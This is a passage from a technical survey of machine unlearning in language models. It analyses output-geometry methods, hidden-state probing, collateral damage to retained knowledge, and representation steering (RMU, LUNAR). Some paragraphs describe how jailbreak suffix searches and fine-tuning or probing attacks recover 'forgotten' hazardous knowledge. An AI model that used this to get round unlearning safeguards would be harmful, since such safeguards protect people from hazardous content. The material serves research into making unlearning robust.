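Each rival token v adds a flat boundary at right angles to w_t − w_v. Together, these boundaries enclose a wedge-shaped region, and a state inside it can move some way along w_t without changing the answer. In the earlier two-token example, with w_t = (2, 0) and w_s = (0, 2), t wins wherever the first coordinate is larger than the second. The states (2, 1) and (5, 1) both produce t, but their logits for t are 4 and 10, so they lie on different planes. The state (2, 3) lies on the same plane as (2, 1) but produces s.

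"Only at right angles" must therefore be an approximation about the states that occur in practice. It could be a good one, because final normalisation gives hidden states similar lengths, which limits how high a logit can go, and a token needs a fairly high logit to beat tens of thousands of others. But it can hardly be exact. A probability of 99% for Paris corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and a probability of 40% to log-odds of −0.4. If both states lie on one plane, the entire difference of 5 must come from the other tokens' logits. Anyone with access to the hidden states could check this.

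Showing that nearly all the variation is at right angles to w_t would also prove little. If hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, each direction would hold about 0.02% of the variance, whether or not it was related to Paris. The observation would be informative if the states that produce "Paris" varied clearly less along w_t than along comparable directions, such as the unembedding vectors of other cities. Kim and colleagues do not describe such a comparison in their abstract.

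### What a move within the plane does to the output

A move within the plane leaves the logit of Paris unchanged but may raise that of London. Researchers use the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to see which moves affect the output. This gives perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, each with a singular value that measures how far a step of length one along it moves the logits as a whole. Steps along the directions with the smallest singular values barely change the logits, so they might seem harmless.

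Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the component of the final hidden state that lies in the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

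The reason lies in which tokens the change affects. For small changes, the shift in the prediction (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities) is approximately

½ Σ p_t p_v (δ_t − δ_v)², summed over all pairs of tokens

where δ_t is the change in the logit of t. A pair counts only if both tokens are likely. If Paris and London have 50% each, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 shifts the prediction by 0.02. The same change to two very unlikely tokens shifts it by almost nothing, although the logits have moved just as far. Xu found that the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two leading tokens lies disproportionately in that last 5% of directions. That difference is also what sets the boundary between the two tokens' regions, so a state can cross the boundary while most logits hardly move.

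The effect was uneven across texts: the total change in prediction exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68% of them, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the excess loss. Even so, the effect shows that a plane on which the logit of Paris is constant can contain many different predictions.

In earlier layers, the same kind of direction can matter without reaching the output directly. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, shuffled the components along the last 5% of directions between the token positions of a prompt, in layers 20 to 23. In one test, the prompt included a passage with a false statement that the model should follow instead of its own knowledge. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases before the shuffle and 22% after it. With an equivalent shuffle of directions from the middle of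 the range, chosen to do the same general damage, the figure was 81%. Shuffling the last 5% had almost no effect on questions about cities, which the model had to answer from its weights (100% before, 99% after). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

So directions that barely affect the logits can carry information that later layers use. In these experiments, however, that information came from the prompt. The results don't show that such directions also carry the facts unlearning is meant to remove, which are stored in the weights.

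### Does the token or the query drive the build-up?

The claim about the build-up concerns the curve of the answer's logit-lens score across layers. If the token matters more, the curves for the capital of France and the invented author's birthplace (both Paris) should rise at the same layers and by similar amounts, while the curve for the capital of Italy (Rome) differs. If the query matters more, the curves for the two capitals should be similar. The author's curve might, for example, rise later because the model learned that fact by a different route. With enough prompts, a researcher can measure how much of the variation between curves is associated with the token and how much with the type of query.

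Such a comparison can easily favour the token, because two Paris curves can look alike for reasons unrelated to how the model recalls either fact. A long unembedding vector produces larger scores in every context, and frequent tokens may score fairly high even where they are wrong. Subtracting the average Paris score at each layer over prompts with other answers would remove much of these effects. Selecting only prompts that the model answers with "Paris" also makes the curves more alike, since they must all end high enough for "Paris" to outscore every other token.

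This is in some tension with the same group's later work on TULIP, in which Kim and colleagues report that the layer where an answer forms varies widely between inputs. But their inputs have many different answer tokens, so the token could still explain part of that variation. Settling this would require comparing formation layers among contexts that share an answer.

### From a shared direction to shared weights

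Even if both observations hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because training changes weights, and two contexts can use the same direction without using the same weights. For example, a layer could have two neurons that both write along w_t, one active only for the question about France and the other only for the question about the author. The two build-up curves could be identical, and both final states could lie on the same plane, but weakening the second neuron would not affect the answer about France. In the earlier derivation, this is the case where the inner product of the two contexts' activations, a_f · a_r, is zero.

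*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) states the general result that, to first order, an update leaves the retain loss unchanged if and only if it is at right angles to every retain example's gradient. What counts as a right angle depends on the optimiser. These gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, so the condition depends on how the model computes each answer as well as on where the final states lie.

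If the unlearning method trains the output matrix, the plane does help the argument. As derived earlier, the harm to a retained context is then proportional to h_f · h_r. Suppose both states give t the logit c. Each state then consists of the same component along w_t plus a remainder at right angles to it, r_f or r_r, so

h_f · h_r = c²/‖w_t‖² + r_f · r_r

The first term is positive and the same for every retained context on the plane. It is the harm that comes only from sharing the token. In the worked case, the first term is 16/4 = 4 and the second is −1, so their sum is 3, the inner product found earlier.

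How much the first term matters depends on how closely hidden states align with w_t. If the cosine between them is 0.3, the first term makes up only 9% of a state's squared length, so the harm would depend mostly on how similar the contexts are. For states of equal length, a retained answer would lose 9% as much score as the forget answer if its remainder were unrelated to the forget input's. It could lose nearly as much as the forget answer if the remainders were similar, and could even gain score if they pointed in opposite directions.

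If the output matrix is frozen, the argument requires evidence that the layers below use much the same weights to produce t in both contexts. A token-driven build-up would make this more plausible, but the two-neuron example shows that it wouldn't prove it. Kim and colleagues write that suppression "inevitably compromises performance on those contexts", but their two observations support only the weaker claim that such harm is likely.

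### Moving only the forget input

Kim and colleagues designed their method, Break the Output Geometry (BOG), to preserve the same-output plane and move only the forget input off it, along w_t. They set how far the input moves with a margin derived from the model's "cross-target statistics", which their abstract doesn't define. The term probably refers to the scores a token receives when some other token is the answer. If so, Paris would end up with about the score it usually has when the answer is a different city.

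The diagram below illustrates the two-token example in two dimensions, with an invented margin. F is the forget state and R is the retained state. Both start on the plane where t has a logit of 4. Suppose t typically gets a logit of 1 when s is the answer. The forget state then moves to F′, where t's logit is 1.

```
at right angles to w_t
   2 |                   :
   1 |    F' <---------- F
   0 |                   :   plane: logit of t = 4
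  -1 |                   R
     +----+----+---------+-----> along w_t
     0   0.5   1         2
```

| State | Logit of t | Logit of s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, before the move | 4 | 2 | t (88%) |
| F′, after the move | 1 | 2 | s (73%) |
| R, before and after | 4 | −2 | t (99.8%) |

Ordinary logit suppression methods such as gradient ascent and NPO also use w_t, but they push the forget state in the direction opposite to w_t − w̄, where w̄ is the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors. In the example, this lowers the logit of t and raises that of s by equal amounts, so the state moves towards the rival as it leaves the plane. BOG moves the state only along w_t, which is the shortest move that produces a given drop in the logit of t. In a real model, the rivals' logits would still change somewhat, because their unembedding vectors overlap with w_t. BOG also stops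 pushing once the state reaches the margin, whereas gradient ascent has no stopping point.

None of this protects the answer about France, because no choice of direction can. Suppose an update to one layer responds to the forget context's activations a_f and writes along some direction d. The forget answer's logit then changes in proportion to (a_f · a_f)(w_t · d), and the retained answer's in proportion to (a_f · a_r)(w_t · d), where a_r is the retained context's activations. The ratio between these changes is the same for every d, so writing exactly along w_t changes the retained answer's logit by the same amount as writing along any other direction that lowers the forget answer's logit equally.

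The protection has to come from what the update responds to. If a_f = (2, 1) and a_r = (2, −1), an update that responds to 0.25 × the first coordinate + 0.5 × the second gets 1 from the forget context and 0 from the retained one. It can therefore lower the forget context's answer without changing the retained one's. A method that preserves the plane must find such combinations. Two states on the same plane differ only in directions at right angles to w_t, and this variation within the plane makes selective forgetting possible.

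A loss on retained examples could teach a model to make this distinction for the contexts it trains on. Whether the distinction extends to contexts outside the retain set, such as the question about France in TOFU, has to be tested. Kim and colleagues report a better forget–retain trade-off on TOFU, but their abstract gives no figures, and TOFU's averages can't show whether BOG spares same-token knowledge in particular. The group's TULIP experiments don't include BOG as a baseline, and TULIP's loss drives the alignment with w_t to zero instead of stopping at a margin.

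### What stays at right angles

BOG's target displacement changes one of the thousands of components of the forget state. The rest may still encode where the author was born. The tokens for "French" or "Seine" have their own unembedding vectors, so a differently worded question might still recover the fact.

Much of the remaining information is legitimate, because the oracle's hidden state for the same question also encodes the author's name and the fact that a city should come next. The problem is any remaining information that singles out Paris as the true birthplace.

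Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a theoretical account of how a fact can stay in the hidden state without appearing in the output. They split a hidden state R into its average, a component along one direction v and a remainder at right angles to v. Let S be the sensitive content, Z the output token and C the context. Let μ_S be the state's average position along v for a given S. They call v ε-insensitive if a unit step along it changes no logit by more than ε, apart from a change common to all logits, which softmax cancels. Then

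information about S in the output: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

information about S in the hidden state: I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

where N(μ_S), the entropy power, measures how widely μ_S is spread and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S, while the hidden state can hold as much information about it as one likes.

The theorem assumes noise that is independent of the context. A transformer computes its hidden state deterministically from the context, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to one. The basic point still holds without the noise, because an output matrix that ignores a direction gives the same output whatever the hidden state's component along it. BOG also differs from the theorem's setting because a direction at right angles to w_t has no effect on the logit of t but can strongly affect the logits of other tokens. Content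 that BOG leaves in such a direction can therefore reach the output more easily than the theorem's hidden content.

To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix, or probe, on the hidden states of each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each probe to produce the answers to 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. One question, from a set of news articles, asked in what year a stag party took place. The model answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but in both cases a probe on layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. Probes recovered substantial forgotten content on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even for methods that leaked little at the output.

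Some of that recovery may come from the probe's own training. On TOFU, a random 80% of the forget questions would normally include most of the questions about each author, and a full output matrix has enough parameters to learn a good deal from them. Running the same probe on the oracle would show how much the probe can answer when the model never had the knowledge. The main results don't include that comparison.

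*One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also argues that an image classifier's outputs are not enough to judge forgetting. The paper examined 14 unlearning methods on two datasets. A single linear map, fitted on held-out data, exposed information that the outputs no longer showed.

As a remedy, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). During unlearning, PARS trains probes to read the forget text from several layers and trains the model to make those probes fail, along with an NPO loss and an ordinary loss on the retain set. On the news articles, after an attacker briefly fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set, it reproduced less of the original text than a model trained with a method designed to resist such attacks (a score of 26.8 against 41.3). The improvement was smaller on questions about the articles (45.3 against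 50.1).

By Reisizadeh and colleagues' own measures, much of the knowledge tested by TOFU remained after unlearning, although their introduction claims perfect forgetting based on how often the model's answer implies the true one. In their table, that rate is 13.0% for PARS, 15.6% for SimNPO and 26.7% for the model before unlearning. After relearning, PARS and NPO are tied at 20.4%. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 75.9 for NPO.

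The aims of PARS and BOG also conflict. BOG limits the change to one direction to spare other knowledge, but such a narrow change may be fragile. TULIP, which also targets a single direction, loses much of its forgetting under 4-bit compression, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this narrowness is the reason. PARS penalises any information about the forget text that a probe can read from the chosen layers, so it may change many more directions, including some that retained answers use. Its NPO term still lowers the logit of "Paris" in the forget context. Removing more of the fact could therefore bring back the interference that BOG was designed to avoid.

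## Does the damage follow the shared token or the shared context?

Whether suppressing "Paris" in one context harms another depends on whether the other context also ends in "Paris" and on how similarly the model represents the two contexts. Kim and colleagues stress the token in their argument about the same-output plane, while others stress the context. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two entities superposed when the model's hidden states for them align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, regardless of whether they share an answer. An update that shifts one entity's hidden state then also shifts the other's, even if nobody asked to unlearn the other.

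Suppose again that the fact to forget is an invented author's birth in Paris. Retained facts then fall into four cases:

| | Similar context | Dissimilar context |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer token | Another invented author was born in Paris | The capital of France is Paris |
| Different answer token | Another invented author was born in London | Salt contains sodium |

Damage should appear in the top row if it follows the token and in the left column if it follows the context. Both explanations put the other Paris-born author at risk and neither does so for the sodium in salt, so we can only distinguish them by checking the capital of France, which shares the token, and the London-born author, who shares the context. Both explanations may also be true, in which case every case except the salt is at risk.

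"Context" here has to mean the model's activations, whose similarity need not match a reader's judgment. Two sentences with the same meaning can have quite different activations, and one shared word can make the activations of unrelated sentences similar.

### A product of two similarities

As with the last layer earlier, the update to any weight matrix at one token position is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the vector of activations that enters the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. The overlap between the update for a forget context and the update for a retained one, entry by entry, is

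⟨g_f a_fᵀ, g_r a_rᵀ⟩ = (g_f · g_r)(a_f · a_r)

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives

cos(update_f, update_r) = cos(g_f, g_r) × cos(a_f, a_r)

The model computes the activations before it gets to the answer, so they depend on the context alone. The answer token comes in through the gradient. (The context affects the gradient too, because it determines which rival tokens are likely and what the later layers do.)

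In the two-token model from earlier, the forget state and the retained state with the same answer have a cosine of 0.6 and gradients that point the same way, so their updates overlap by 0.6. The retained state with the other answer is closer to the forget state, with a cosine of 0.8, but its gradient points the opposite way, so the overlap is −0.8 and unlearning made that answer more likely.

A two-token vocabulary exaggerates this last effect, because lowering one token's probability necessarily raises the other's. In a real vocabulary, suppressing "Paris" may raise the probability of "Madrid", lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the gradients for the two answers compare.

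### Paris, Madrid and París

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured such overlaps in Llama-3.2-1B. They computed the model's update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and its cosine with the updates for other sentences:

| Sentence | Answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is | Madrid | 84% |
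| The French capital, in German | Paris | 54% |
| The French capital, in Spanish | París | 48% |
| The French capital, in Russian | Париж | 16% |
| The French capital, in Portuguese | Paris | 4% |
| Two fictional capitals | Solitude, Edoras | 37%, 19% |
| Four facts from chemistry | such as sodium | 7–10% |
| The library is | quiet | −1% |

The highest overlap is with a sentence that has a different answer in the same template, as we would expect if the damage follows the shared context. No cosine is larger than 1, so if one token position dominates the updates, both factors in the identity must be at least 0.84 in size in some weight matrix. The gradients for "Paris" and "Madrid" were therefore probably very similar, although the tokens differ. This fits Sondej and Yang's plots of one middle layer, where the activations look very similar across facts and the gradients do too, though less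 so.

One plausible reason is that the most likely alternatives to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" may not be other cities. A small model might well continue with "a" or "the". Making "Paris" less likely then partly means making the model less likely to name a capital at this point, and that hurts "Madrid" as well. Sondej and Yang list forgetting what "capital" means among the ways a model could make "Paris" less likely.

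They also report that unlearning the Paris fact hardly affects false statements. Take "The capital of Spain is Lisbon". The activations just before the answer are identical to those for the true statement, because the model has not yet seen the answer. Any difference in overlap must therefore come from the gradient. The main competing answer to "Lisbon" is the correct one, "Madrid", so what the two capitals share largely cancels out of the gradient. If the false statements in the test were of this kind, a similar context was not enough to produce a large overlap.

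The translations count more strongly against the token explanation. The German and Portuguese sentences both contain "Paris", but the German one overlaps 54% with the English fact and the Portuguese one only 4%. The Spanish sentence spells the name differently and still scores twelve times as high as the Portuguese one. Sondej and Yang suggest that the transfer depends on words resembling the English ones, since "ist" and "es" look like "is" while the Portuguese "é" does not. That would make sense if the position right before the answer contributes most to the update. The shared name was not enough to create much overlap by itself, since the Portuguese sentence scored lower than the facts about salt and diamond.

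Sondej and Yang write that unlearning Paris unlearns Madrid "84% as strongly", but they measured the similarity of two updates, and no answer had to be lost for it to be high. For a small step, the retained answer's loss of log-probability relative to the forget answer's is

loss_r / loss_f = cos(update_f, update_r) × ‖update_r‖ / ‖update_f‖

where ‖·‖ is length. The figure of 84% is right if both updates are equally long. But the length shrinks as the model becomes more certain of an answer, roughly in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gave Paris a probability of 80% and Madrid 95%, the Madrid update would be about a quarter as long, and Madrid would at first lose log-probability only about a fifth as fast as Paris.

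The evidence is also limited to one forgotten fact in one small model, with at most a handful of sentences for each row of the table. The appendix with the translations does not include the most direct test of the token explanation, which would be an English sentence that ends in "Paris" but is about another subject.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with text on biological hazards as the forget set. The 50 directions along which the activations on this text vary most also accounted for 36% of the variance on ordinary biology text. Projecting these directions onto the vocabulary gave broad words such as "virus" and "RNA", and even "the" and "in". An update that uses these directions will affect a lot of text, whatever token comes next.

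In relative terms, the top directions are more specific to the forget set than the bottom ones, so their conclusion that the top directions are not specific to it at all is overstated. By their own figures, activations varied about four times as much on the forget text as on the retained text along the top directions, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the bottom ones. The top directions are dangerous to edit because activations on the retained text also vary a lot along them.

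### Damage near the forget set

If similar activations cause the damage, retained examples should suffer more the closer they lie to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression. They fit a model to n examples by least squares, run T steps of gradient ascent on one example x_f, and compare the result with a model fitted without x_f. For a retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of the refitted model by

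excess loss = (x_q · x_f)² · c · σ² + a remainder of order 1/n

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the number and size of the steps and on x_f, but not on x_q.

Every step moves the weights along x_f, so it changes the prediction for x_q in proportion to x_q · x_f. Because the loss is squared error, the excess loss is proportional to the square of that dot product. A retained example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one therefore has nine times the excess loss of an equally long one with a cosine of 0.3.

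The theorem supports the context explanation less strongly than it appears to, because it doesn't test the effect of sharing a token. A linear regression has a single output, so all examples share the same output direction. The proof in effect holds the gradient factor fixed and shows what the activation factor does.

They also study a method that gives the forget examples random labels while it keeps training on the full retain set. Under idealised conditions, the scores of the retained training examples converge to those of a retrained model. The scores of other inputs may differ from the retrained model's if part of their representation lies in the directions that the forget examples span. A question about the capital of France isn't in TOFU's retain set, so its scores could differ in this way.

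Dolgova and Stich also tested image classifiers, where the label takes the place of the answer token. They removed half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all retained images was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the remaining couch pictures was only 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. As we saw for TOFU, this kind of damage is hard to see in an average.

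Even so, the remaining couches make up only about half a percent of the retained images, so their 33-point drop explains less than 0.2 of the 1.3 points lost overall. The rest of the loss was spread thinly across pictures with other labels. The couches also share both their label and their appearance with the deleted pictures, so both explanations predict that they would be damaged. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits gives clearer evidence. When Dolgova and Stich deleted all the nines, the other digits lost more accuracy the closer they were to nine in the classifier's representation. Those digits have different labels, so a shared label can't have caused the loss.

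Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found a similar pattern in language models. They measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set by

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the example's hidden state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the forget set's hidden states. Closer examples had drifted further from the original model's answers after unlearning, as measured by ROUGE-L. When they trained more often on the closest retained examples, the score on neighbouring knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting barely changed. (The benchmark, RWKU, tests knowledge about real people. Its retain score consists of questions about neighbouring facts, so extra training on neighbours was likely to help.)

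This correlation doesn't separate the two explanations as well as it seems to. Near the output, hidden states that lead to "Paris" share a component along that token's output direction, so a retained example can count as close just because it has the same answer. Ruling this out would require comparing retained examples that are equally close to the forgotten one but differ in whether their answer is the forgotten token.

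*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports a cleaner test, because it varies how a model stores knowledge while keeping the text the same. The experimenters trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects inside the models to varying degrees. They then made each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less on other text under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under another. All six models learned from the same articles, so the words that biology shares with other subjects can't account for the difference. Those shared words could still account for some of the damage that remained in the most separated models.

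The similarity can also be superficial. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes the Challenger disaster as a forget topic, and one of its retained questions asks which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answers L. After unlearning with GradDiff it answers S, and after RMU, a representation-level method, it only repeats the word "Answer". Most of the methods did disproportionate damage to questions of this kind. *BLUR* (2025) puts forgotten terms into the wrong options of multiple-choice questions. In an abstract algebra question, for example, it replaces one wrong number with "Mpro", a term from the forgotten material on biological hazards. The correct answer stays the same, but some unlearned models answer incorrectly or at random. In both tests the forgotten word is in the prompt and not in the correct answer, so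 damage can occur without a shared answer token.

### Questions with the same answer

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for "shortcut unlearning", where a model learns to avoid an answer whatever the question. The test uses 664 facts from Wikidata about 200 famous people, such as Tom Cruise's citizenship. It also includes 4,671 questions, about seven per fact, that have the same answer but concern other people or things, such as Andy Warhol's citizenship. The model has to pick the right answer from three options and write it out. Unlearning stops once the model does no better than chance on the forget set, so the methods are compared at a similar level of forgetting.

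The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after unlearning 5% of the facts. The ordinary test questions cover other facts about the 200 people.

| Model | Method | Ordinary test questions | Same-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Gradient ascent | 37 | 42 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gradient ascent with retain term | 8 | 13 |
| Gemma-2 2B | NPO | 25 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Gradient ascent with retain term | 19 | 28 |
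| Gemma-2 9B | Gradient ascent with retain term | 6 | 18 |

Same-answer questions lost more accuracy than ordinary ones in 16 of the 17 combinations of model and method that Yang and colleagues tested at this size. With 1% of the facts to forget, gradient ascent with a retain term left accuracy on ordinary test questions unchanged but lowered it by 12 points on same-answer questions. That drop amounts to only five or six questions, because 1% is six or seven facts with some 45 same-answer questions. With 10% to forget, ordinary questions lost more than same-answer ones under three of the four methods. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered accuracy by 23 points on ordinary questions and 12 on same-answer ones.

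The 5% results don't isolate the effect of the shared token, because same-answer questions often resemble the forgotten question in other ways too. In one published example, the model is trained to forget where Khloé Kardashian was born and then tested on where Jamie Grace was born. Both answers are Los Angeles, and the probability the model gave the second answer fell from 0.56 to 0.26. But the two questions also have the same wording. The benchmark has no matching set of birthplace questions with other answers, so we don't know how much the probability would have fallen for a singer born in Chicago.

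The ordinary test questions are a poor substitute for such a set. They cover many relations, so fewer of them resemble the forgotten question. Some probably also share its answer, since many famous people are American. The same-answer questions are also about subjects outside the 200. The models knew these subjects less well before unlearning (80% against 86% for the smaller Gemma model), and weaker knowledge may be easier to damage.

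The best hint of a separate token effect comes from Yang and colleagues' method, KLUE, which updates only 5% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. To choose them, it scores how much each neuron contributes to the forgotten answer. It then pairs the same answer with random questions and subtracts a multiple of the neuron's average score on those pairs. This excludes neurons that promote "Los Angeles" regardless of the question.

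When Yang and colleagues left out the subtraction, accuracy on same-answer questions fell by 7 points, from 75% to 68%, and ordinary test accuracy fell by 3. This would be expected if some neurons push an answer in any context and weakening them especially damages same-answer knowledge. But this is only one ablation on one small model. Leaving out the subtraction also made the model worse at forgetting paraphrased questions, so it may simply have led to a worse choice of neurons overall.

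### How far each explanation holds

The context explanation is better supported. There is evidence that unlearning damages knowledge with a similar context but a different answer, as in the London-born author's case. It comes from update overlaps in a language model, the digit classifier, and questions that merely contain a forgotten word. In the experiment with the six Wikipedia models, changing how much knowledge is shared inside a model also changed the damage.

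None of these researchers has measured lost accuracy for the capital of France while holding the similarity of the contexts fixed. The KLUE ablation suggests that sharing a token has some effect, though the Portuguese sentence suggests it is not a large one. Neither result supports Kim and colleagues' stronger claim that suppressing a token must harm every context that ends in it.

A weaker version of the token explanation is still quite likely true. When two contexts already produce similar activations, a shared answer should usually make their gradients more alike and so increase the damage. That would fit the larger losses on most of FaithUn's same-answer questions. It would also mean that the birthplace of the other author born in Paris is at more risk than either the birthplace of the author born in London or the capital of France.

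## Moving the forget input's hidden state, at a fixed layer or behind a gate

Output-level methods lower the score of "Paris", so their updates run along an output direction that every "Paris" context uses. Representation-level methods instead change the hidden state that the question about the author produces, well before the output. If that state no longer leads to "Paris", the model stops giving that answer. These methods don't change the later layers or the output matrix, which turn hidden states into words for every input, including the question about France.

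### A random destination

The standard method of this kind is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced along with the benchmark itself. Newer methods outperform RMU, but it remains the usual baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it as the only comparison on two larger models.

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

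L = average over forget texts of ‖h_ℓ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain texts of ‖h_ℓ(x_r) − h_ℓ^frozen(x_r)‖²

Here h_ℓ(x) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, averaged over the text's tokens, and "frozen" marks the model before unlearning. The vector u is a random unit vector, and c is a fixed scale. The first term pulls the states of all forget texts towards the same point, c·u. The second term, weighted by α, holds the states of retain texts where they were. Training updates only layer ℓ and the two layers before it, so in Zephyr-7B, with ℓ = 7, more than 20 later layers stay unchanged.

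Different runs of RMU push forget states in similar directions, even though each run draws its direction u at random. RMU draws each component of u uniformly between 0 and 1, so every component is positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas two truly random directions would be nearly perpendicular.

An early version of the paper moved hidden states in a meaningful direction. The method, then called CUT, used the difference between the model's states for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a dangerous subject. This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran RMU with a random vector and got nearly the same drops, from 63.7% to 28.6% on biosecurity and from 58.1% to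 56.5% on MMLU. A meaningful direction seems to have been unnecessary, at least for these two scores.

We can repeat the earlier interference calculation for RMU. The gradient of the forget term with respect to the hidden state is 2(h_f − c·u). If a weight matrix in layer ℓ receives activations a_f from the forget text and a_r from a retained one, a step of size η shifts the retained state by

2η (a_f · a_r)(c·u − h_f)

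The shift in a retained question's hidden state depends on how closely its activations resemble those of the forget text. It does not depend directly on whether the answer is "Paris" or "Madrid", because this expression contains no unembedding vector. RMU should therefore do most of its damage in contexts similar to the forget text.

The retain term is weakest on text close to the forgotten subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* uses general Wikipedia text as its retain set because training on text closer to those subjects tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again.

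### Why steering lowers confidence, and how far to push

Huu-Tien and colleagues explain RMU's effect on the output by assuming that training succeeds completely. Every forget token then reaches layer ℓ as c·u + ε, where ε is a little noise. Let g be the function that the remaining layers compute, J its derivative at c·u, and W the output matrix. The logits are

W g(c·u + ε) ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

The first term is the same for every forget text. The later layers no longer receive information about which question the user asked, so the answer can't depend on it. Huu-Tien and colleagues expected such a model to be unsure of the tokens it generates. On 3,260 WMDP questions, the highest logit at each generated token did tend to be lower after RMU, and it varied less.

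The formula explains the loss of information better than it explains the low confidence. It allows W g(c·u) to strongly favour one token, in which case the model would be confidently wrong. Low confidence is plausible because the later layers have never processed states near c·u, but the evidence for it comes from the measurement rather than the formula.

Huu-Tien and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why RMU resists jailbreaks that search for a string of tokens to append to the prompt. The search follows the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the tokens. If the state ends up near c·u whatever the tokens are, that gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. This argument doesn't apply to attackers who fine-tune the model.

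The scale c has to suit the layer. With c = 10, a forget state of length 5 has to double, while one of length 50 has to shrink to a fifth. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that the forget loss fails to converge when the state is longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. They also found that deeper layers are less sensitive to noise in their input, so disrupting them takes a larger change to that input. Their Adaptive RMU scales c by the length of each forget state. It works at most layers and takes no extra computing time, though it still uses one layer for the whole forget set.

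### A refusal as the destination

RMU leaves the reply to a forgotten question to chance. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, choose a destination that produces a readable reply. They collect reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These are either harmful requests or 200 questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

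r = average activation on the reference prompts − average activation on the forget set

LUNAR trains the model so that each forget activation a becomes a + r, while activations on the retain set stay the same. It changes only the weight matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward block in one layer. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compare the resulting replies with model refusals. They look for replies that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and don't cite an irrelevant reason such as danger.

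They also give a closed-form solution for the matrix, which shows what the edit does to a retained input. Let h be the activations entering the matrix, and let H stack these activations for all forget and retain tokens. Apart from a small effect of the regularisation constant λ, the solution adds s(h)·r to the matrix's old output, where

s(h) = hᵀ (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Σ h_f, summed over the forget tokens

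The edit thus has one fixed direction, r, and a strength, s(h), that varies with the input. The solution makes s(h) as close as possible to 1 on forget tokens and 0 on retained ones. If no linear function of h can separate a retained question from the forget set, the edit pushes that question partway towards refusal.

On PISTOL, LUNAR's Deviation Score, which combines forgetting and retention, was 2.9 to 11.7 times better than that of earlier methods. But *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LUNAR as a baseline on TOFU's 5% split and found considerable damage outside the forget set. ROUGE-L fell most on the questions most like the forgotten ones: from 0.98 to 0.69 on the other invented authors, from 0.93 to 0.71 on real authors and from 0.91 to 0.80 on world facts.

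As with the geology author from Karachi, a refusal differs from the oracle's output. When asked for the date of a forgotten PISTOL contract, the oracle gives a wrong date, while the LUNAR model replies that it cannot determine the date. Shen and colleagues count the refusal as an advantage, which they call controllability, but it may also reveal to the user that information has been removed.

### Nearby retained states as the destination

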